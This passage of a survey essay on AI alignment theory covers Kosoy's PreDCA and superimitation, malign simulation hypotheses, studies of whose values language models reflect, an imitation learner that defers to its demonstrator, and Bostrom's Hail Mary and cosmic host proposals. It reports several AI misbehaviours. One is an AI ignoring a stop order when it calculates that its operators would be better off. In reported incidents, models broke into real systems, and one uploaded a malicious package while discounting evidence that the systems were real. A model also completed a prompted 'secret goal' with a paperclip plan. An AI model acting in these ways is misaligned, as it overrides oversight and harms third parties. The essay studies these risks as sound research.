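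| D: another planet | The species that built the AI | Discards the hypothesis | Serves a member of that species |

The filter avoids some of the problems with telling an AI to ignore simulations. It keeps an ordinary Earth where engineers tested the AI on a detailed model of its users, because the engineers are human. Discarding B does no harm, since the people in A want the same things. If somebody rewrites C as a single program with no outer universe, the filter won't find any simulators, but the program will be longer because it has to include a description of the altered values.

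However, the filter fails if the simulators are human. If our descendants run the simulation in C, the classifier labels them benign, and the AI serves them along with the people whose values they changed.

Distinguishing the builders in world D from us requires a classifier specific to humans. They are presumably about as intelligent as we are, and they built the same AI, so g and computing power would not distinguish them. A model of the human brain would, but like a long recording, it would also make D very improbable, because the builders there would almost certainly put a model of their own brains into the code instead, and their AI would discard Earth. If D happened anyway, the AI would discard the true description of its own world and would not help its builders.

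### Whether the AI and its user would agree

Kosoy suspects that PreDCA might work without the filter. She bases this on the conjecture that two physicalist agents will reach similar conclusions if they live in the same universe, observe each other closely and start with similar prior beliefs, even when they describe the world in very different terms.

The conjecture is false for agents whose hypotheses predict only their own observations. An AI may be much more influential than its user, which would give simulators much more reason to simulate the AI's point of view than the user's. The AI would then give far more weight to simulation hypotheses than the user would.

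A physicalist AI and a physicalist user should disagree less about how likely it is that they are in a simulation. If the AI watches its user closely, a simulation that fools the AI indefinitely has to simulate the user in detail too. A physicalist user thinks she might be anywhere her program runs, so she should consider the simulation about as likely as the AI does, even though it was built to fool the AI.

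If the conjecture is true, every hypothesis the AI comes to believe contains the user, and she would believe it too if she could reason as well as the AI. Simulators could influence the AI only through a hypothesis that still points to her, and nobody would need to write a classifier.

Simulators might succeed with a rough imitation of the user that she would not recognise as herself. Kosoy doubts this, because the imitation has to be good enough to fool the AI. If it turns out to be a problem, Kosoy would make the AI's agent detector accept rough simulations as well, but the detector might then also accept a muman.

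A proof might also have to assume that the two agents have similar utility functions. The argument would then be circular, because it would assume what it is meant to prove, that the AI and its user come to want the same thing. Kosoy acknowledges that this could make the result "a useless tautology", though she hopes there is a way around it.

We also don't know whether people reason like physicalist agents, or how close a person's prior beliefs are to the ones designers would give an AI. Evidence can correct small differences, but perhaps not before the AI does something irreversible. Agreement with the user also doesn't make a belief true. In C, the AI and the altered user would agree, and the AI would serve her altered values.

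### Physicalist superimitation

By 2023, Kosoy had turned PreDCA into a protocol called physicalist superimitation. She later renamed the protocol computational superimitation and the underlying theory formal computational realism. "Superimitation" means pursuing the same goals as someone else, but much more effectively. The AI might be more effective because it has more ways to act and observe than the person it imitates, or a faster computer.

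In the simplest version, the AI finds all the agents in each hypothesis and identifies the user, instead of sorting precursors. It discards any hypothesis in which it finds no user or several. In each remaining hypothesis, it infers the user's utility function from her program and her past, up to the point where the AI begins to influence her. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, evaluating each hypothesis with its own user's utility function.

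Kosoy doesn't think this is the best way to combine the hypotheses. In a more elaborate version, the AI also infers each possible user's prior beliefs, then works out what the possible users would agree to if they bargained. If they fail to agree, the AI follows the policy from the simple version.

The AI identifies the user by a short causal loop. It starts up in a room with her, she sees everything it prints, and it watches her through a camera. The camera would also let the AI tell World A from World D, unless the other species looks like us. The builders in D fare better than they do under PreDCA with a human classifier, because their AI isn't instructed to reject them. In C, however, the altered user passes every test, so superimitation relies on the agreement conjecture to stop an AI on ordinary Earth from wrongly concluding that it is in C.

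*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines an AI as aligned with a user if it maximises the expected value of her utility function according to her own beliefs. The user presumably wants an AI that knows more than she does, and one that starts from her beliefs will still make better decisions after seeing more evidence. If it started from different beliefs, it might come to trust a malign simulation hypothesis that she would never have accepted.

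### Outcomes worse than nothing

Until 2025, the theory required a strange assumption, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, that running more programs never makes things worse. They had to assume this because the original bridge transform can show that a universe runs a program, but can never rule out that a program is running somewhere.

Suppose an agent cares only about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Under the principle, having neither is the worst outcome and having both is the best, even if the agent is in agony in the red room. More generally, the principle implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome and that adding a separate world full of suffering is never bad. Most people disagree, so an AI that had to obey the principle couldn't fully represent their values.

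Kosoy and Appel thought monotonicity might do little practical damage. The AI would choose badly if its only options were the end of everything and something even worse, but by then something would already have gone seriously wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some terrible, though it would usually have no reason to. However, an AI that serves several people might try to satisfy each with a separate world, which is a problem if one person cares about what happens in another's. A year after publishing the theory, Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to it.

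Ogren presents a solution, the conservative bridge transform, with mathematics from Kosoy. It starts with the distributions that the old transform allows and keeps mainly those in which physics determines as few computational results as possible. A hypothesis can then imply that certain programs are not running, so an agent can prefer a universe that doesn't run them.

The new, conservative transform has a drawback that the old one lacks: by becoming more certain, the AI can arrive at a possibility it had previously excluded. Suppose there is one program, which outputs 1 or 2, and only one possible physical state. If the AI's hypothesis leaves everything open, the conservative transform implies that the universe doesn't run the program. If the AI then narrows its hypothesis to "the output is 1", the transform implies that the universe does run it.

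Kosoy and Appel originally looked at a similar change, but considered it an easy way out and expected it to interfere with learning. Ogren regards monotonicity as resolved and the lack of a learning theory as the biggest remaining gap. Without that theory, nobody can tell whether the change would interfere with learning.

### Weak points and missing proofs

The proofs so far concern the mathematical tools. Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform always exists, that it gives the lamp result above, and that under certain conditions a physicalist agent evaluates its options the same way as an ordinary agent. Ogren proved that applying the conservative transform a second time changes nothing. No one has proved that the definition of a precursor picks out an AI's makers, that the penalised g recovers what a person wants, or that an AI and its user would agree, and Kosoy describes superimitation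 as informal.

She lists three main concerns about PreDCA. First, the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual gaps, like the one in Maria's case. Second, she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because it requires knowledge from outside computer science. Third, once the AI is confident it has found the right people, it will defer to them only as far as their inferred utility functions require, so it will ignore an order to stop if it calculates that they would be better off if it continued.

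The third concern makes the other two more serious, because if an AI confidently chooses the wrong user, the people operating it may be unable to correct it. Kosoy responds that nobody has defined deference precisely enough to say what a solution would look like, and that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. She also suggests combining PreDCA with a principle for avoiding catastrophic mistakes caused by ignorance.

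One reader objected that PreDCA assumes harmful influence comes from hypotheses, such as those that contain simulators, when it could also come from the way the AI searches for hypotheses. A practical AI can't examine every hypothesis, so it would use complicated shortcuts to find good ones. Something with goals of its own might develop inside those shortcuts and favour a hypothesis that gets the user slightly wrong in a way that changes what the AI does.

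Kosoy answered that the AI would not use such shortcuts. Its learning algorithm would come with a proof, or at least a well-supported conjecture, that it converges on the correct hypothesis with high probability. She also hopes that a theorem about agreement will rule out every harmful hypothesis, including the subtle ones. Such an algorithm would answer the reader's objection, but nobody has yet found one for physicalist agents. The objection still applies to an AI that learns by training a large neural network.

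## Whether training on human text settles whom a model represents

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a large neural network to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they adjust the network until it behaves like a helpful assistant. Humans wrote most of the pretraining documents, so it may seem that a language model can't mistake another species for its makers and doesn't need a pointer.

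The amount of text supports this view. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so half a page carries about 1,000 bits, which was enough to rule out accidental matches in the search for a recording. A page about a wedding, with a nervous father and a cake, is also full of details that another species would be unlikely to share. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained even small research models from scratch on 500 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

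The way a network learns also helps, because the argument that the universal prior is malign assumes a learner that considers every program. Training only makes small changes to billions of numbers to improve the network's predictions slightly. The finished network does a limited amount of calculation for each token, far too little to run a civilisation. Its training data may include Bostrom's simulation argument, but it can predict the next line of a recipe without any hypothesis about simulators.

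In the four test worlds, a library of human text provides the same kind of evidence as a very long recording. It almost rules out D for a model on Earth, and it teaches a model in D what its own builders mean by "human". But it can't reveal alterations in C that haven't yet affected what people write.

A model also can't learn from its training text what situation it is currently in. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, examined four incidents. The prompts said that the models were in a simulated hacking exercise without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, where they broke into other organisations' systems. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that everything was simulated. Separate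 copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had discounted evidence that stood in the way of its task, and withdrew its earlier claim that the models had simply believed their targets were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, and an internal research model stopped once it realised that its surroundings were real. These incidents concern the models' beliefs about their setting, so they are not evidence about whose values the models had learned.

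### Who wrote the text and whose wishes count

Knowing exactly who wrote the training text would not settle whom the model should serve. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a pretrained model continuing a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what Linda wants, what David wants and what sort of author would write about them. Nothing in the story indicates which of the three an assistant should help. Similarly, a model that learns to continue a wartime ministry's bulletins has to represent what the ministry wanted the public to believe, which may be very different from what the public wanted.

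Marks and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but it explains some odd behaviour. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". In another test, researchers wrote the start of a private thought in which Claude Opus 4 was about to mention its secret goal, and the model completed it with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. They suggest that the network got it from stories about AI takeovers, which would mean it learned from human text a goal that practically no human has.

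Tice and colleagues measured the effect of such stories by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying only the text about AI. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. On the questions based on articles, the model with ordinary training data chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered that rate to 31 percent. Instead adding documents about well-behaved AIs, amounting to about 1 percent of the training text, lowered it to 9 percent. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised it from 45 to 51 percent.

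The good examples also lowered the rate from 40 to 6 percent on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, while the bad examples had no effect on those questions. The difference between the ordinary model and the one with good examples remained after post-training. The models were small and the questions were multiple-choice, so the percentages may not carry over to large assistants. Still, adding a small share of text written by other language models changed the models' choices more than removing nearly all the ordinary discussion of AI did.

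### Whose answers models give

Researchers have used opinion surveys to study which people a model resembles. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from American polls to nine models and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer. They scored each model's match with a group of people from 0 to 1, with answers closer to the group's scoring higher. If everyone in a group picks the first of four ordered answers, a model that always picks the second scores two thirds, and one that always picks the fourth scores zero.

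"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" reports that each of the 60 demographic groups it examined was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was. OpenAI's davinci, which had only pretraining, scored 0.77 for similarity to both very conservative people and liberals. Its text-davinci-003, which also learned from human feedback, matched both groups less well, scoring 0.66 with very conservative people and 0.72 with liberals. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer, whereas real groups are divided. The models that OpenAI had tuned were generally closest to liberal, educated and well-paid people, which roughly fits what OpenAI had published about the workers who supplied its feedback. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match a little, but the disparities between groups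 remained.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT model's answers with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations who had taken the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs and morals. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model to each question. The model's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, while those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the least similar. Among the 49 nations with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, more distant nations tended to resemble the model less (r = −0.70). The researchers suspect that the training text is responsible, because people in poorer countries are less likely to use the internet or to write where AI companies collect data.

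Researchers asked a language model how an average person might complete the sentence "I am ...". It mostly gave personal traits, as Westerners tend to, while people in many other societies more often mention family and social roles. So a designer who told this model to serve "the average human" would have used a term that the model associated with a rather unusual minority.

Newer models tend to have values far from those of any country. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using ten broad values such as security, tradition and achievement. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. Distances from the worldwide average were about 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.97 for GPT-5 and 1.51 for Gemini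 2.5 Pro, compared with an average of 0.53 between humans. This is compatible with the earlier result, since a model can be closest to the United States and still be far from every country.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 11 of 21 representative models gave less varied answers than the population of any country. That comparison is a little unfair, because one person who took the survey a thousand times would also vary less than a nation. Some of the distance between models and people may also come from the questions, since it is hard to say how a language model ought to rate the importance of an exciting life. But post-training clearly matters, because it moved the answers of the Qwen models almost directly towards the human average and those of early Llama models in quite a different direction.

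A developer's nationality has a limited effect on whose values its model expresses. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten Chinese and ten American models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. One survey had 36 statements about morality, and the other asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, although the Chinese government requires Chinese models to embed socialist values. On the second survey, the tilt towards Americans was about ten times as large as the difference between Chinese and American models. Prompting the models in Chinese, or telling them to answer as a Chinese person, reduced the tilt only slightly.

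In the moral survey, even the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, so a tilt towards Americans doesn't by itself prove that a model has American values. However, Haslett and colleagues found that all 20 models tilted substantially more than the average Chinese answers did.

None of these studies directly measures whom a model would serve. A nurse can look after a patient whose politics she dislikes. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that matching a group's opinions isn't always desirable. A model's answers still matter when an instruction is vague, because the model has to fill the gaps with somebody's assumptions.

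### Predicting a group's answers and speaking for it

A model can predict what a group thinks without giving that group's answers as its own. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, asked four models 101 survey questions in several versions. One version mentioned the user's country, another asked the model to answer as if it came from that country, and a third asked it to predict how a person from there would answer. On average, GPT-5.4's ordinary answers were 0.34 away from the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1. Mentioning the user's country reduced this distance by 0.007, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073. Prediction also brought two of the other models closest to the human answers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well in all three versions.

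*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this difference to post-training by comparing three pretrained models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economics. When the models answered as individual respondents, the pretrained versions reproduced the spread of real answers better. For the largest model, the average error was 0.44 before post-training and 0.64 after. When the models instead estimated how many people would choose each answer, the post-trained versions did better, with errors of 0.46 before post-training and 0.35 after. The pretrained models shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models doubled them, as if people fit the stereotypes of their groups.

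The newest models also did better at estimating survey results than at playing individual citizens, though these tasks were tested in separate studies with different questions. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 estimated survey results and correctly identified the direction of 79 to 83 percent of 382 differences between groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), six models, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, played individual citizens, and none got the direction right in more than 51 of 110 comparisons.

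Pretraining seems to give a model a good deal of information about what different people want, but it doesn't determine which of those people the model will represent. Developers influence that in post-training, often through a reward model, a second network that scores the assistant's answers in place of human judges. How well reward models match the preferences of different social groups is an open question, according to *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025). Developers can also find out what a population thinks by asking some of its members. *Synthetic social data* (2025) compared six models with the World Values Survey and found that even small or skewed samples of people represented the population better than the models' answers did.

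### An imitator that asks for help

An AI could avoid inferring anybody's values by copying what one chosen person does. It wouldn't need to know whether that person likes coffee or is anti-rational and hates it, because she orders coffee either way. The danger is that a wrong hypothesis about her might fit all her past behaviour and then take control at a bad moment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that limits this danger. Its first author is the Michael Cohen who argued with Christiano about simulators. The imitator works as follows:

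1. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, the person it copies. Each has a prior weight, which the imitator updates by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator chooses an action.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model stays in the leading set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
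3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the imitator answers a woman's messages, and its leading set contains one model of a human woman and one of a muman who wants crystals.

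| Action | Human model | Muman model | Probability that the imitator acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Order crystals | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The imitator never orders crystals by itself, and the remaining 0.5 is the probability that it asks the woman. If the muman model had predicted crystals with certainty, all three minimums would have been zero, so the imitator would have been certain to ask. Any choice by the woman other than crystals would then have eliminated the muman model. The muman model may have far more weight than the human one, but this doesn't matter as long as the human model stays in the leading set.

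The guarantee depends on the list containing a correct model of the demonstrator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume it does, with some prior weight w. They prove that this model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 1/1,000 and α is 1/100,000, the probability is at least 99 percent. While the correct model stays in the set, an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in control remains unlikely with the imitator in control, provided that an action has the same effects whichever of them chooses it. The protection is fairly weak, because an event may become much more likely than it was under the demonstrator, but it applies however bad the event is.

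The imitator pays for this with questions. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and there are N possible actions, then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ N × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

The sum is finite, so questions become rarer, but they may never stop, so the demonstrator has to remain available. With three actions and the values of w and α above, the bound is about 7 × 10^19. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound exists.

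An imitator can need far less help in practice. In one toy example, a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, and there are about half a million possible models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, with roughly 12,000 steps per run calling for a recommendation, the imitator asked her for help an average of about 487 times per run and never lost a client.

Simulators are a harder case than restaurants. Because α must be smaller than w, the limit grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. If the honest model starts with a weight of 2^−122, as the earlier comparison of program lengths would suggest, the limit exceeds 10^146. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a long series of questions, so that the correct model gains weight before the imitator acts alone. This works if the wrong models soon make different predictions, but a muman behaves exactly like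 a human until the decisive moment. The designers also have to estimate w to choose α, and the paper gives no general method for estimating it.

An ordinary language model lacks this protection. It produces one set of probabilities for the next token and has no built-in rule that returns control to a person when rival explanations of its training text disagree. Developers could train several networks and call a human whenever they differ, but networks that learned from the same text may all make the same mistake, and nobody can show that any of them is a correct model of a human. Developers would also have to choose that human. The theorem concerns a single demonstrator who answers the imitator's questions, but a language model learns from text by millions of people who want different things.

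## What to aim for if humanity cannot be located

If designers run out of time before any method of finding human beings works reliably, they will need a goal that leads to a tolerable outcome and doesn't depend on locating humanity. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) suggests making the AI follow the lead of superintelligent AIs that other civilisations may have built, in this universe or others. If some of those AIs have values close enough to ours, the result could be far better than a universe full of paperclips. Bostrom considers this second best to coherent extrapolated volition, which nobody knows how to program.

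With such a goal, it matters much less who built the AI. The AIs in worlds A and D would look for the same distant superintelligences and act in much the same way, so a mistake about which species typed the input would do little harm. But humans would get only what those superintelligences chose to give them.

### Ways to follow other AIs

In the original version, the AI copies the physical structures that it believes alien superintelligences would build. It can predict them only roughly, so it needs a measure of how similar a copy is to the original. By a crude physical measure, a large man is more similar to a cylinder of his size and mass than to a small man, so an AI using it might build cylinders. Designers would also have to define space, time and matter in code, and those definitions could fail when the AI changed its theory of physics, as the definition of carbon did for Soares's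 diamond maker.

Another version has the AI follow the instructions that alien superintelligences would give if asked. The AI predicts how one would reply to a hypothetical message that describes the AI's situation and requests a program to run. A friendly superintelligence might send a program that carries out the extrapolated wishes of the civilisation that asked, and it would be better at writing one than we are. But a selfish superintelligence would send a program that served its own interests.

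This version requires a definition of the reply channel, a way to reason about a conversation that never happens, and an agent detector that works in a world model the AI hasn't formed yet. Superintelligences should score higher than people on a measure of agency like Kosoy's, so they may be easier to detect, and the AI doesn't have to tell one species from another.

In a simpler variation, the AI searches its world model for signals that alien AIs have actually made in the hope that somebody would build an AI to look for them. The AI then only has to recognise the signals. But the alien AIs know nothing about Earth, so they may be unable to help particular people here. They might also waste enormous resources trying to outdo one another's signals.

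Bostrom's new idea in the paper is to give the AI a goal that it can't satisfy alone but that other AIs can satisfy using few resources. The goal might be for a "cookie", such as a particular one-megabyte file, to exist in every region of space as large as the part we can observe. He calls this a porous value because, like a sponge, it fills a large volume but leaves plenty of room for other things. Alien AIs make cookies, and in return our AI uses some of its resources as they would like. The two sides never communicate but instead predict each other's goals and actions, an arrangement known as acausal trade. An alien AI that wished us well could use its influence to have our AI help the local inhabitants, whom our AI knows much better.

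For this trade, the AI has to recognise the file and estimate how many alien AIs make it. The file should be easy for us to specify and for a superintelligence to guess, but hard for a civilisation at our own level to discover. A superintelligence doesn't have to guess correctly the first time, because it can make 10^24 different files if each takes no more resources than a floppy disk.

Bostrom explains why the human genome fails as a cookie meant to let only AIs from human-like species trade with ours. In a small universe, probably nobody else has our DNA, so nobody can make the cookie. A universe large enough to contain other species with our DNA also contains so many civilisations that almost every other plausible genome is wanted by at least one of them. An alien AI could then make nearly any genome and satisfy one of these civilisations, whatever its own ancestors were like.

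### Telling independent AIs from copies

Suppose our AI wants as large a fraction of superintelligences as possible to make a cookie. There are 100 of them, and only one is willing to trade. It can raise the fraction to 1 percent by making a cookie. But if it first makes 9,900 copies of itself, 9,901 of the 10,000 AIs will make cookies, and it will control 99 percent of what our AI cares about. If every alien AI does this, together they may use as many resources competing as they stand to gain from the trade. Copies would also distort the other versions by sending extra instructions or making extra signals.

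Bostrom therefore wants to count only AIs that originated independently, meaning that no other superintelligence caused them to exist, even indirectly. Our AI must then work out the history of each AI it counts. If it can, a superintelligence gains no extra votes by simulating a million altered Earths, each with its own AI.

The rule leaves an incentive to stop other AIs from arising, since fewer rivals means a larger share. Our AI might even interfere with the formation of new universes if it expected their AIs not to make cookies. Bostrom considers excluding every AI that ours could affect. This would slightly raise the chance that no AI qualifies, but he thinks that may be worth accepting.

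Large numbers of alien AIs cause problems even without copies. If infinitely many trade with ours, each one's share of influence falls until it is barely worth making the cookie. Bostrom would limit the trade to the nearest AIs, up to some fixed number. If many AIs want the same cookie, ours may also wait for another AI to trade for it, so he suggests counting only cookies that alien AIs make specifically to trade with ours.

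Designers could also try to select alien AIs that are likely to be friendly. For example, Bostrom supposes that AIs descended from something like a copied brain are friendlier than those produced by artificial evolution. The AI could then listen only to the first kind. A direct test for human-friendly values would be better, but designers who could write one might not need the Hail Mary.

### Bostrom's calculation in galaxies

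Designers don't have to choose between a porous value and a more ambitious goal. Let U1 be their best attempt at human values, and let U2 be the fraction of independent alien AIs that make a cookie. When U1 is not negative, Bostrom's combined goal is

U = U1 × (1 + γ × U2) + ε × U2

The number γ sets the importance of cookies, and the tiny number ε makes the AI care about them even when U1 is zero. If U1 mistakenly rewards the AI for paperclips, alien AIs still have something to offer it.

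Bostrom imagines a paperclip maximiser that controls 10^11 galaxies and has a γ of 0.1. He calculates that it would trade away 10^9 galaxies to persuade 1 percent of alien AIs to make a cookie. He then makes three pessimistic assumptions.

| Step | Remaining share | Galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| The paperclip maximiser trades galaxies away | | 1,000,000,000 |
| Alien AIs capture only part of the gains from trade | 1% | 10,000,000 |
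| Only some alien AIs have any human-friendly values | 1% | 100,000 |
| Those values have only part of the say in their decisions | 1% | 1,000 |

A thousand galaxies would therefore go to human benefit. However, Bostrom's starting figure follows from the formula only if γ is 1. With a γ of 0.1, raising U2 from 0 to 0.01 multiplies the AI's score by 1.001, so the AI would give up only about 10^8 galaxies, and humans would get 100.

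If one of the three shares is a thousand times smaller, the estimate of 1,000 galaxies falls to one, and the corrected estimate of 100 falls to a tenth of a galaxy, which is still ten billion stars if the galaxy has 100 billion. The argument can still hold if its guesses are very wrong, but it fails if any share is zero. It also assumes that the unfriendly alien AIs are, on balance, indifferent to us, since any that wanted to harm us could trade for influence in the same way.

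The definition of U2 matters as much as the guesses do. Suppose U2 were the fraction of regions of space that contain a cookie, and only one region in 10^200 contained a superintelligence. All the superintelligences together could then raise U2 by only 10^−200, which is too little for our AI to give up even one atom in return.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, gives a different reason to pay attention to other civilisations. The cosmic host is the entity or group whose preferences prevail at the largest scale. It could consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may live in a simulation. Its members may share norms, as countries share the Geneva Conventions, and he argues we should build an AI that respects those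 norms.

Bostrom's argument is partly prudential, since the cosmic host may be able to affect things we care about, and partly moral. If you share a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who all want the window open, you have a reason to leave it open even if you are strong enough to close it. In the Hail Mary approach, other AIs are a means of helping human beings. The host's norms might instead require us to give something up, though Bostrom thinks they may let each civilisation use some of its resources as it likes.

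The host might not be content with an AI that has the same goal as its members. If every existing superintelligence wants high reward for itself, another that wants high reward for itself does them no good, and they would prefer one that wants high reward for them. "High reward for me", like "whoever built me", refers to someone different depending on who says it.

Norms could arise even among civilisations that never meet. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that if we take into account the values of distant agents who reason like us, they are more likely to do the same for us. Our choice is evidence about theirs, even though it doesn't cause it. To get the full benefit, everyone should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' utility functions. An AI that did this would have a target group spread over the whole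 universe.

In March 2026 a critic objected that the cosmic host depends on a series of assumptions, each of which needs the ones before it:

1. Advanced civilisations are rational in roughly our sense.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about distant places.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence can discover what they are.

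The critic pointed out that an advanced civilisation might merge with its environment, hide from possible attackers, or sleep for billions of years until the universe is colder and it can compute more efficiently. Messages between stars take too long for ordinary negotiation, and cooperation of Oesterheld's kind requires minds that reason alike. If weak civilisations obey a rule only because a strong one can force them to, the critic would call it domination, not a norm. The threat of force could still be a reason for caution, but it is a poor moral reason.

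The last assumption is the biggest problem with using cosmic norms as a fallback. Bostrom's argument that a host exists may be sound, but it gives an AI very little information about what the host wants. The AI would have to guess, and simulators who could influence its guesses would have a new way to control it.

### How much other civilisations' values overlap with ours

The Hail Mary helps us only if some powerful agents elsewhere care about beings like us, and cosmic norms are more likely to suit us if the agents who set them have values like ours. The main reason for hope is that similar pressures may shape intelligent species everywhere. Their ancestors had to find food, avoid injury and reproduce, so many of them may have something like pleasure and pain. A species that builds computers also needs many individuals who cooperate and learn from one another. Cooperation can evolve when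 helpers are related to those they help, when others return favours, when a good reputation brings help, or when cooperative groups outcompete the rest. None of these conditions is unique to Earth, so concern for offspring and some sense of fairness may be common.

Another species' values may resemble ours only in general ways. Bees defend their relatives, as humans do, but an intelligent species with a social life like that of bees might see nothing wrong with sacrificing individuals for the hive. Partial overlap with our values can also be worse than none, because a species with feelings like ours might enjoy the suffering of its enemies, whereas a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would be indifferent to it.

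Civilisations that want to expand will control more galaxies than those that don't, so the agents with the most resources should tend to have values that favour expansion. This would make them more like one another, but not more like us. A civilisation that stopped to ask whether it was spreading suffering might lose territory to one that didn't care. But a patient civilisation could occupy space first and pursue its real values later. If most do this, competition for space selects for early expansion, and we could infer little from it about their ultimate values. According to *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, research on what aliens value might also help us predict what our own successors will value.

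These arguments mostly concern species, but the Hail Mary relies on AIs. A species may evolve kindness and then build an AI that has none. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden, 2023), which studies Oesterheld's kind of cooperation, therefore treats evolved aliens and misaligned AIs separately. An AI that shares its alien makers' values belongs with the aliens. Misaligned AIs probably have minds less like ours and face different decisions, so our choices are weaker evidence about theirs. Finnveden would be surprised if this kind of cooperation required us to give random alien values more than half the weight of our own, and isn't sure that it requires us to give misaligned AIs' values any extra weight.

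Finnveden also points out that cooperation gives a misaligned AI a reason to spare us only if somebody far away values the survival of distant civilisations like ours more than other uses of the same resources. General goodwill towards living things may not be enough.

One alignment researcher roughly guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves with misaligned AI. That would hardly affect Bostrom's calculation, since two thirds of the potentially friendly AIs would remain. If 99.9 percent of species failed, only one in a thousand of those AIs would remain, and the number of galaxies would fall from a thousand to one.

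Cosmic norms may be more vulnerable to such failures. Bostrom suggests that almost all alignment failures, in every civilisation, might push AIs in the same direction. The host could then consist mostly of AIs that share a goal none of their makers wanted. He accepts that such a host might prefer our attempt at alignment to fail too, because that would produce another AI that shares its goal. An AI that deferred to this host would pursue the outcome that value learning was meant to prevent.

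### Averaging over species or betting on one

An AI that can't identify its makers could also divide the universe among all the species that might have built it. If there are 1,000 candidates and 10^11 galaxies, each species gets 10^8. The AI could instead give everything to its leading candidate, which in this example has a 60 percent chance of being the right one. The table shows the expected value for the makers on a scale from 0 to 1, with Bostrom's thousand galaxies for comparison. It assumes that galaxies given to other species are worth nothing to the makers.

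| How value grows with the number of galaxies | Bet on one species | Equal shares | Bostrom's 1,000 galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.00000001 |
| With the square root | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.0001 |
| With the logarithm | 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Half of all value comes from the first galaxy | 0.6 | 0.99999999 | 0.999 |

If value grows in proportion to resources, averaging is far worse than a confident bet, even one with only a 1 percent chance of being right. But if people mainly want a good life for themselves and those they love, the tiny share they get from averaging gives them almost everything they want, while the bet carries a 40 percent chance of losing it all. Bostrom describes human values as resource-satiable because we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of 100 galaxies. He acknowledges that this doesn't hold under some moral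 theories. A utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible values the billionth happy person as much as the first.

The number of candidates also matters. With a million species, each gets 100,000 galaxies, and the logarithmic value falls to 0.45, below the bet's value. An AI with a vague idea of its makers could spread its resources too thinly to help any one species much.

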